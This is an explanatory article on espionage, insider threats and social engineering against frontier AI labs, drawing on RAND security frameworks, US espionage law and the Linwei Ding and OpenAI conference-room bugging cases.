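# Espionage and social engineering aimed at staff of frontier AI labs

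## What a spy could want from an AI lab, and why staff are a way in

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They hold secrets that foreign governments, rival firms and criminals have reason to want. An outsider can seek those secrets by breaking into a lab's computers, or by recruiting, threatening or tricking its staff, or simply getting them to talk. Intelligence services use the term "human intelligence" for collecting secrets through people. Social engineering is narrower, and means deceiving or pressuring someone into giving access or information. The two routes often overlap, because many computer break-ins start with an employee who believed a false message.

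### What there is to steal

The most obvious target is the model itself. A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of learned numbers, called its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that the computing power, data and engineering that make a model expensive to build all go into producing this file. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs. To run the model, the thief needs its architecture (the layout of its parts), which a skilled person might work out from the weights, and computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The thief can then use the model without restrictions, and the lab can't monitor or stop that use.

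The size of frontier model weights makes them easier to defend. They already ran to terabytes in 2024, and RAND expected them to grow. Nobody can memorize that much data, so a lab can protect the weights by keeping them on a small number of servers and watching for large transfers.

A spy could also want algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines these as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems materially better or cheaper to build and run. An insight can be a new model design, a training recipe, a way of cleaning data or a cheaper way to serve answers. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

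Some insights, such as a custom training pipeline, run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. Experts who took part in the study said that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to guard.

Stolen weights give a thief one ready-to-use model, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. Someone who had obtained the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have made any language model they were able to train far more usable. Without chips, data and engineers, an insight is not worth much,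 except to sell to somebody who has them. Insights also go out of date, some within weeks. They are therefore most useful to well-equipped states and rival labs that can act quickly.

Neither RAND study gives safety research, the work of finding and reducing the dangers of AI models, its own category, so the case that spies would want it rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Some of it is also ordinary know-how, since the feedback method just described makes models both better behaved and more useful. A lab's records of testing its models for dangerous abilities, or of looking for ways past its own safeguards, are more worrying because they would spare a malicious user a good deal of trial and error. The findings can fit in a document or a list, and sometimes the conclusion alone is enough. But much safety research does good by being shared, which makes it harder for staff to judge what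 they may discuss.

A spy could also want business and government plans, such as release dates, research directions and the terms a company would accept in a negotiation. A rival could time a launch around these plans, and a government could bargain knowing what the other side would accept. Listening to one well-chosen meeting may be enough to learn them. As an example of the stakes outside AI, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite press reports that in 2004 Australian agents posing as aid workers planted listening devices in East Timor's cabinet room during talks over an oil treaty worth billions.

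### Measuring attackers and defences

RAND's 2024 study is based mainly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier labs but only two specialists in insider threats. It lists 38 attack vectors, each a single technique that brings an attacker closer to the model weights, and sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity.

| Class | Rough scale of one operation | Typical attackers |
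|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
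| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. RAND makes weaker claims for the higher levels. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, but only that one "could plausibly" claim an SL5 system stops most operations of the highest class.

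RAND put insiders, meaning people who misuse their authorised access, in OC3 with the criminal gangs. Insiders have far less money and skill than a gang, but they don't have to break in. A lab at SL2 has therefore not prepared for its own staff misusing their access, even though it may have done everything ordinary good practice calls for. RAND named insiders as one of the biggest risks for such a lab.

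Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker classes and built a second ladder, ISL1 to ISL5, for insights. Each rung takes the weight protections of the same number as given and adds to them, from tidier office security at the bottom to sealed facilities at the top. A lab can stand on different rungs for different assets, say SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. The list of vectors grows to 44. Six are new, and five of those come down to somebody talking, watching or listening: former employees who share what they know, strangers who draw secrets out in conversation, people who read a screen over a shoulder, surveillance from outside a building and surveillance from within it. (The sixth is the poisoning of training data so that a model later leaks secrets.)

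The researchers consulted twenty experts to find out which attack vectors matter, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by worksheet. Participants answered yes or no on whether each technique was feasible, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. The researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews. Participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including OC1, and repeatedly described them in discussion as the first priority.

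Even an amateur with $1,000 can be a threat here, because the attacker doesn't have to be skilled. The paper attributes the success of a group of attack vectors, including former employees and social engineering, to human and procedural failures on the defender's side.

The ratings are only informed opinion that staff are an easy way in. Just three of the twenty experts listed human intelligence as an area of expertise, and the yes-or-no votes on feasibility do not measure how often anyone uses these techniques. In 2024 RAND told its raters to picture an average technology company with SL1 defences. The 2026 team adapted the same method, and if it kept that instruction, its ratings describe an easier target than a well-guarded lab. Agreement was also weaker in the RAND study, whose experts shared a general worry about insiders but gave very varied answers about human intelligence techniques.

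### Four kinds of insider

Staff let secrets out for different reasons, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

Some staff are recruited and work willingly for someone else, for money or a cause. RAND gives two examples from government. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, after Cuba recruited her through her objections to American policy in Central America. Robert Hanssen of the FBI claimed he spied purely for money. RAND pointed out that a recruiter can pose as anyone and fit the story to the target, so an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear from someone who appears to want to slow it down. That employee could betray the lab while sincerely believing that this would make AI safer. A foreign service can also train its own person and then help them get hired.

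Adversaries coerce others by threatening them or their families with physical, legal or financial harm. RAND describes adversaries who create their own leverage instead of relying on an old secret in the target's life. They ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, then tell the target that this was a serious offence and that they will report it unless the target does more.

Some employees steal material with no handler directing them, whether to found a company, impress their next employer or get even with their current one. Because nobody approached them, colleagues have no approach to notice or report, and any trace of the theft is likely to be in the company's own systems.

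The last group is careless talkers, who are not strictly insiders because they don't want to misuse anything. Intelligence officers use elicitation, a friendly conversation designed to draw out information while hiding its purpose. Researchers are good targets because they work in a field that values open discussion, are less guarded at conferences and dinners, and, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, may not know which technical details count as secret. RAND attributed a large portion of all insider risk to people without malice.

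### What American prosecutors must prove

American law classifies the same conduct by who was meant to benefit and whether there was a secret. The first two offences, both under the Economic Espionage Act, concern trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) defines a trade secret as information in any form that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. A lab that lets a technique circulate freely may therefore find it harder to claim that the technique was stolen.

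To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received the secret without permission, and intended it to economically benefit someone other than the owner, including the defendant. They must also show that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner, and that the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum sentence is ten years.

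Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one. The benefit need not be economic, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1133. 18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors. Proving the link to a government is often the hard part. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, extends the offence to organisations that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. An engineer who copies files for a truly private start-up abroad commits theft of trade secrets, but copying the same files for a state-run laboratory can be economic espionage. If the charge is attempt or conspiracy,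 the material need not have been a trade secret, as long as the defendant reasonably believed it was.

The third offence, often called acting as an unregistered foreign agent, doesn't require stealing a secret. The U.S. Code's *§ 951. Agents of foreign governments* makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to act in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. Accredited diplomats are exempt, and so are people engaged in lawful commerce in most circumstances. Someone who befriends lab employees on a foreign officer's instructions could be guilty before learning anything of value.

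An employee who carelessly reveals a secret is probably safe from all three charges because they lacked intent. The stranger who drew it out of them is at greater legal risk, because the Economic Espionage Act covers secrets obtained by deception.

### Taking capability without touching staff

A rival can acquire part of a model's ability without help from the lab's staff by training its own model on the first model's outputs. This technique, called distillation, is common and often legitimate. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese labs had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Outsiders can hardly measure how much a lab gains from such a campaign, and it remains unsettled whether model outputs count as trade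 secrets. Because distillation could also explain a rival's sudden progress, that progress is weak evidence of a spy on the staff.

### The spies nobody caught

Nearly everything the public knows about espionage comes from operations that eventually failed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of known cases will therefore be too low, especially for the best attackers.

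The record is probably skewed toward certain kinds of theft as well, because copying thousands of files leaves logs that make good evidence in court. An employee who explains a training trick over dinner leaves no such trail and may not realize they have given anything away. If insights are as easy to pass on in conversation as RAND's experts believe, court cases will over-represent people who took documents, and the absence of convictions for talking is very weak evidence of how much talking goes on.

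## Linwei Ding: the Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, was a software engineer at Google who copied roughly 14,000 pages of internal documents to a personal account while he looked for work, and later for investors, in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Seven months later the judge threw out the espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand. Both sides are appealing. Prosecutors showed the jury logs of Ding's uploads and many of his private messages, so outsiders can follow the theft almost month by month.

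### What Ding could see and what he copied

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. Part of his job was to make graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models, run efficiently. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his work gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines that house them and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. An indictment contains only allegations, but the jury later accepted the core of this one.

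Ding copied internal documents from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He pasted text and screenshots from them into Apple Notes on his company MacBook, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal Google cloud account. He moved 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 over three months, according to The Wire China's account of the trial. He moved 1,255 documents in all. Prosecutors picked out 105 of them, totaling 2,425 pages, as trade secrets.

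They sorted these into seven categories. Three covered the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip Google designed for AI: the specifications of its main components, the design and performance of the chips and the machines built around them, and the software that manages them. Two covered Google's GPU machines and their software. The last two covered SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, including a chip on the card and the software that runs it.

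The 105 documents did not include model weights, so they would not have let anyone run Gemini, Google's AI model, but they described in detail the kind of data centre that trains it. Expert witnesses for the government testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that took Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it very implausible that anyone could use the documents to replicate even parts of the system. Both sides could be right, since documents can save an experienced team a lot of work without being enough to build from.

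### Two companies in China

Ding's first known contact was with Julian Li, a job recruiter in China, with whom he began exchanging messages on the Chinese app WeChat in August 2020. The Wire China reports that Li put him in touch with six companies between 2021 and early 2022, with little success. One of them, Meituan, thought he had too little experience in GPU development. After another interview, the feedback was that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because its systems were so self-contained.

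Then Li introduced him to Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data security start-up. They spoke in May 2022, the month of the first uploads. In June Yuan offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. Ding accepted and did not tell Google.

That August, Yuan asked Ding to brief Rongshu's staff on an internal Google library and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding answered that the rules covered documents, but not a person's knowledge after they left the job. At the time, Ding still worked at Google and was copying its confidential documents.

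Ding spent most of the following winter in China. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he and Yuan planned a venture to build supercomputers for training language models, and in April 2023 they pitched it to three well-known investment firms. None invested, and one wanted more detail on how the system would work. Prosecutors linked the dates, arguing that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for more technical detail. They offered no evidence that he forwarded any document to anyone.

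He and Yuan then seem to have parted. Ding set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and on 30 May 2023 he applied to MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator in Beijing. Prosecutors alleged that he faked a reference by opening an email account in the name of a Google vice president who had never met him. When MiraclePlus asked the supposed vice president for a call, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program. It is unclear whether the call took place. MiraclePlus accepted him and in November agreed to invest for seven percent of the company.

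That autumn Ding also sought ties with the Chinese state. He met with a state-owned company in Shanghai and officials of a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing, and he listed Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, as a prospective customer. Around the start of December he applied to a talent plan overseen by a Shanghai district.

The Department of Justice's indictment describes Chinese talent plans as state-sponsored programmes that encourage people doing research abroad to bring their knowledge to China in return for salaries, research funds, laboratory space or other benefits. The FBI has warned that such plans give people a reason to steal. Prosecutors used Ding's application to one as evidence of intent, though they did not charge him for applying. He had written in it that his product would give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". But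 applicants for government money tend to tell the government what it wants to hear, and Ding wrote this seven months after his last upload to the first account.

### Why Google missed the copying

Google had many security controls. Guards and cameras watched its buildings, and staff had to scan a badge to get in. Employees needed two-factor authentication to log in, and Google limited the network access of anyone travelling to China. Its data-loss software logged transfers out of the network, including those to personal cloud accounts. Google also compared badge scans with the internet addresses of employees' logins. If someone appeared to be in two places at once, the system was supposed to raise what Google called an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team.

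Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that a data-loss tool called WebProtect relied partly on contextual clues, such as a document's author or the internal folder it came from. Pasting the material into Apple Notes removed those clues. An engineer taking notes on a work laptop also looks normal, and Ding had used Apple Notes since his first day, including for his thoughts on a self-help book and on getting along with colleagues.

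The volume of activity also made the theft harder to detect. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads from company devices a day, and another system captured some three trillion data points on employee activity. A rule that counted files going to personal accounts would not have needed the labels and might have flagged 129 PDFs sent in one day. It would also have raised false alarms, but the trial reports do not give enough detail to tell how many.

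The failure of Google's location check is harder to excuse. Before a trip to China in late 2023, Ding gave his badge to an intern and asked her to scan it from time to time so that he would seem to be at the office. She scanned it on 4, 6 and 8 December, each time placing the badge in California while his laptop was connecting from China. The system existed to catch this contradiction, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag it. The intern testified that colleagues often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring people to return to the office, so the request probably did not seem suspicious to her.

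### An affidavit, then a tip

On 2 December, during that trip, Ding uploaded 66 files to a second personal account, and Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, and the security team suspected that he was about to leave and poach colleagues.

Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned Ding by video on 8 December, at nine in the morning in California and one in the morning where Ding was. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding looked dishevelled and did not seem to be in the office. Badge records showed Ding at work that day. Ding denied having or wanting another job, and said he had saved the files as evidence of his own work. He then signed an affidavit stating that he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed any non-public Google information, and Fuller closed the case.

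Google's logs already held all the earlier uploads in early December, but the company relied on Ding's word while it was investigating him. It found the uploads three weeks later, as soon as it searched his network history. Ding resigned on 26 December. Less than two weeks earlier, after signing, he had downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, according to the Department of Justice's statement on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

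On 24 November Ding had presented Zhisuan at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing, where a slide described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build computing platforms with tens of thousands of chips. A person who is still unidentified told Google about the presentation at the end of December. About an hour later, the security team cut off Ding's network access. It then searched his history and found the year of uploads, and checked the entrance cameras and saw the intern using his badge.

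The laptop stayed usable overnight. The next morning Ding got into the building with a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDF files, about half an hour before Google locked the machine remotely. Copies remained in his personal account, where the FBI later found them under a warrant. Agents had searched his home on 6 January 2024, when he held a one-way ticket to Beijing for the next day.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, described Google's work against insider threats as "horrific". That is one critic's view, but no control seems to have stopped Ding before the outsider called.

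### The trial

Ding pleaded not guilty. His lawyers did not dispute the copying, but said he had taken notes to remember his own work and that prosecutors were turning Google's employment rules into criminal law.

The defence mainly argued that the documents were not trade secrets, largely because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. Prosecutors had alleged in the indictment that Google restricted this material to employees whose jobs related to it. The defence told the jury that more than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents. Some carried no confidentiality notice, and some of the technology already appeared in published patents. Other material was labelled unnecessarily. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that the defence pointed to a cartoon marked "Confidential".

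The lawyers also stressed that Ding had never used, transferred or sold the documents, but copying a secret with the required intent is enough for the crime. After about three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts. The judge, Vince Chhabria, later refused to acquit him of theft or grant a new trial. Chhabria's order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files.

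### Economic espionage without a handler

Nobody at the trial identified a Chinese intelligence officer who had directed Ding. The jury could still convict him of economic espionage because the offence depends on what the thief knew or intended. In 2025 Ding had asked the court to dismiss these charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets. Chhabria rejected both arguments, Courthouse News reported. The statute does not require a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, and a thief can intend a benefit even if it never arrives.

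A company selling supercomputers to state-owned firms could plausibly benefit the state. At trial, prosecutors relied on the talent-plan application and on Ding's dealings with two entities that the Chinese government controls. Even in 2025, Chhabria had thought it more likely that Ding wanted to profit from an opportunity China was offering than that he wanted to help China as a country. According to PYMNTS, the judge called that broader claim "dubious".

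The economic espionage convictions failed because Ding uploaded the trade secrets between mid-2022 and April 2023, while the evidence of his interest in state bodies dated from September to December 2023. At a June 2026 hearing, covered in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, Judge Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer the earlier intent from the later conduct. Prosecutors replied that a reasonable jury could find Ding had planned to work with the state from the start. They also pointed to his December 2023 download, which he made after his contacts with state bodies began. Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen was a new theft, and said prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as one.

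On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted him on all seven espionage counts. The judge wrote that the trial had given no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he intended to give secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). A similar case could still end differently, because prosecutors would have had a much better argument if Ding had approached the same state bodies before he began copying.

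On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine is $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction.

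In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities under a 2022 law against the theft of American trade secrets, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (2026), *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*. The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft. The sanctions were a government decision, not a court finding, and they are somewhat at odds with the prosecutors' account at trial, which presented MiraclePlus as one of the parties Ding deceived. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

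### How a recruited insider might differ

On the evidence at trial, Ding chose what to take, and nobody told him to take it. He did have encouragement from a recruiter, who spent about a year finding him openings, and a prospective employer, who asked about Google's internal library. A lab that watches only for foreign intelligence officers would have seen nothing wrong with either man. The warning signs were closer to those of an employee about to leave for a competitor, such as a second job, an unexplained absence and files going to a personal account.

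Ding was also unusually careless. He needed investors, so he had to advertise, which led to the tip. An employee working for an intelligence service would have no reason to pitch on a stage. The service could pay for the material and collect it privately, and it could warn its source against tricks like the badge scans, which created false records. Google's failure to notice Ding for a year suggests that it had a poor chance, at that time, of catching someone with professional help. The case is not evidence that such a person was there, and labs can learn little from it about how a spy would approach their staff or what pressure might turn them.

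Limiting access would help against either kind of insider because it works regardless of motive. Ding needed some of Google's data-centre documents to do his job, but it is much less likely that 160,000 people needed them.

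## The recording device found in an OpenAI conference room in 2026

Ding took documents, while prosecutors in the next case at a frontier AI lab allege that an employee recorded conversations. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Nine days later, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence yet, so most of the public account comes from prosecutors.

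### What prosecutors say happened

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. Combs reported in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) that he had previously worked at Meta, citing Alfozan's LinkedIn profile. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as a product team engineer.

The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), a press release based on the criminal complaint, says the device was installed on about 28 September, two days before it was found. The recorder was hidden in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or join meetings there.

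Prosecutors allege that on 5 October he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. OpenAI had known about the recorder for five days, and by then a camera had a view of the television. The same day, he left a bag unattended in another room. OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of official statements and press reports. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

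Some coverage has confused these dates. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says the 5 October footage shows Alfozan planting the device, but OpenAI had already found it by then.

### How OpenAI traced the recorder

OpenAI has said little publicly about how it traced the recorder to a suspect. According to the BBC, the company used its own AI models to try to identify the recorder and work out its origin. *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (Bonifacic, 2026) also reports that the company asked its models what the device was. It is unclear how much the models contributed. The evidence in the complaint is mostly camera footage, the bag and records of what somebody typed.

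The chatbot messages may be the most damaging evidence. Prosecutors allege that between 24 and 30 September someone used an account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask a chatbot about building, hiding and remotely accessing a recorder. They say that on 27 and 28 September the user also entered details of the device OpenAI later found, including its MAC address, which identifies a piece of network hardware. If those dates are right, the user knew the address at least two days before OpenAI's staff saw the recorder.

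The records show which account was used, though, not who was using it. Gioino (2026) reported in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* that the FBI says Alfozan was using his wife's account. Prosecutors say the account shared several identifiers with his own, but they have not named the chatbot. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI could have searched the prompts itself, whereas investigators would have needed a rival's help to search prompts from that rival's product.

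### The earlier signs

Alfozan allegedly began asking about meeting rooms well before anyone found a recorder. Between 17 August and 16 September, he allegedly used a productivity tool, which prosecutors have not named, to ask about OpenAI's buildings, the size and calendars of its meeting rooms, and where executives and outside partners met. According to the BBC's report on the complaint, one question was "can you list today's meeting in this room".

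None of this would have stood out on its own, since many people in a company with several buildings ask where a meeting is or walk past a conference room. It looks more suspicious when an engineer with no business in an executive room spends a month asking about meetings and keeps turning up near the door. But the questions were in a software log and the footage was in a camera system, and nobody compares the two without a reason. Google had a similar problem with Ding, whose badge was in California while his laptop was in China.

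It would probably be easier to stop the tool from answering. Few engineers need to know when and where executives meet, so hiding those calendar entries from everyone else would disrupt little work. The door also matters, because if it was unlocked on 5 October, only a rule kept staff out. It is unclear how a man without authority got into the room that day.

It is also unclear why anybody looked behind the television on 30 September. If OpenAI routinely searches its executive rooms, the search worked quickly, but the company was lucky if somebody just happened to notice an odd bundle of toilet paper.

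### A "sophisticated" device

OpenAI called the object a "sophisticated recording device", but the prompts that prosecutors attribute to Alfozan suggest something more homemade. The user who wrote them wanted to build a recorder that ran continuously, stored encrypted audio on a memory card and allowed live listening, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Hobbyists make such recorders from small programmable circuit boards that cost a few dollars, and a chatbot can supply much of the skill a builder lacks. The device was concealed with toilet paper, and a well-funded intelligence service could presumably have hidden it better.

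The recordings were encrypted, so OpenAI could not simply play them back to learn what it had lost. If live listening worked, removing the recorder from the television would not have recovered anything already sent.

One person with cheap parts and a few weeks is near the amateur end of RAND's scale of money and skill, but an employee's badge would have been more useful here than better electronics. The device's homemade look is only slight evidence against professional help, since a careful agency might want its source to use parts that nobody could trace to the agency.

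### Why a meeting is worth recording

When the case became public, OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If that holds, it rules out some of the worst outcomes, but the microphone could still have captured what people said in the room.

According to the complaint, meetings in the room frequently covered proprietary research, product plans, possible deals, and unpublished information about OpenAI's technical progress, priorities and dealings with governments. A rival could use much of this without obtaining the model itself. Knowing which research direction a lab has abandoned can save months of work. A listener could also learn the lab's negotiating position, which was apparently the aim of the bugging in East Timor.

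Speech is also much harder to guard than model weights, whose size makes theft easier to spot. An hour of compressed speech takes up roughly ten megabytes. A recorder that stores sound on its own memory card never connects to the company's network, so network monitoring software cannot detect it.

Compartmentalisation, or giving each person only the information their work needs, protects executive meetings less than it protects documents. Executives need to know about everything, so their meetings combine information that the rest of the company keeps separate. Training staff to resist strangers' questions doesn't help against a recording device, because the people in the room are talking to colleagues who are entitled to hear.

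The remaining defences are physical. A company can lock the room, search it, remove equipment with spare ports, and keep phones and laptops out of the most sensitive meetings. Searchers can use radio signals to detect a recorder that transmits, but they have to find one that only stores sound by hand. Whoever planted that kind of recorder has to return to collect it, which gives the company another chance to catch them, particularly if it leaves a camera running.

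A recording also has limits. Much of any meeting is useless to an outsider, who can't ask the speakers what they meant, and technical secrets go out of date. Sorting through hundreds of hours of speech used to take a great deal of labour, but software can now transcribe and search it cheaply.

Prosecutors' allegations extend beyond two days of recording. In November, they wrote that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report. They alleged that dozens of these were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", and that many included discussion of what "may be trade secrets".

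If that is correct, the recording began weeks before the device went into the television, perhaps with the second recorder or a phone, and perhaps in other rooms. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* that prosecutors also allege he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files. OpenAI gave its reassurance about weights and code in October, before these allegations. Photographing a screen avoids transfer logs, much as Ding avoided Google's labels by pasting into Apple Notes.

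### What the charge covers

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The offence carries up to five years in prison, a $250,000 fine and three years of supervised release. Prosecutors have not charged him with theft of trade secrets, economic espionage or acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and the October press release does not allege that any government was involved.

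Officials spoke about the case in broader terms than the charges. Kash Patel, the FBI director, linked the arrest to counterintelligence, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats". Craig Missakian, the US Attorney in San Francisco, called it a matter of national security. These remarks are not charges, and someone who read only them could easily and mistakenly conclude that prosecutors had accused Alfozan of spying for Saudi Arabia.

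The interception charge is simpler to prove than the other three. Prosecutors don't have to show that the conversations contained a trade secret or that anyone was going to receive them. Because the charge includes endeavouring to intercept, a defendant could still be convicted if the recorder captured nothing useful. Prosecutors may also have chosen it because they could bring it within days of the discovery. Deciding whether a recorded remark is a trade secret takes longer, since someone has to listen to the files and establish what OpenAI had kept secret.

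More charges could follow. Prosecutors said in November that the defence "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete".

### The Saudi contacts

Prosecutors raised Saudi Arabia mainly to argue that Alfozan would flee. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), drawing on WIRED, gives the fullest account of their filing. Prosecutors alleged that throughout 2025 and 2026 he was in frequent WhatsApp contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for a job on a forthcoming AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan allegedly answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement.

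CNBC reported that Alfozan is also a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm that lists a member of the royal family among its partners. Nobody has accused the royal family member of anything. If Alfozan held the post while at OpenAI, it was an outside interest of the kind an employer can ask staff to declare.

Prosecutors say Alfozan, his wife and their son had one-way tickets from San Francisco to Riyadh via Istanbul for 12 October, three days after the arrest. Prosecutors also allege that his wife and son left without him, on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports. The Jerusalem Post reports a broader claim by prosecutors that the Saudi government had booked the family's flights.

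Alfozan's lawyers reject the charge. One of them, William Pernik, said in October that the allegations "appear wholly out of character for him" and that the defence would investigate "who was responsible". His lawyers disputed that he was a flight risk. David Rizk, who has since represented him, dismissed the idea that he was a Saudi agent as "speculation".

The alleged messages fit an innocent explanation. Governments and companies routinely try to recruit AI engineers, and a Saudi engineer might well want a good job at home. Agreeing to take one is not a crime, and a flattering message about a job falls well short of the government direction or control that a foreign-agent charge requires.

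The Department of Justice has accused Saudi officials of recruiting two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015, which makes the suspicion easier to understand but is not evidence against Alfozan. The arrest has also contributed to a dispute over whether labs should treat foreign staff differently.

An espionage case against Alfozan could be stronger than the one against Ding because of the timing. The judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions largely because his contacts with Chinese state bodies came after the copying, whereas Alfozan's alleged contact with the royal began the year before the alleged recordings. Prosecutors would still need something to connect that contact to the recordings, such as a request for information or a file sent to Saudi Arabia, and they have not publicly alleged either.

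### Bail, and a trial in January

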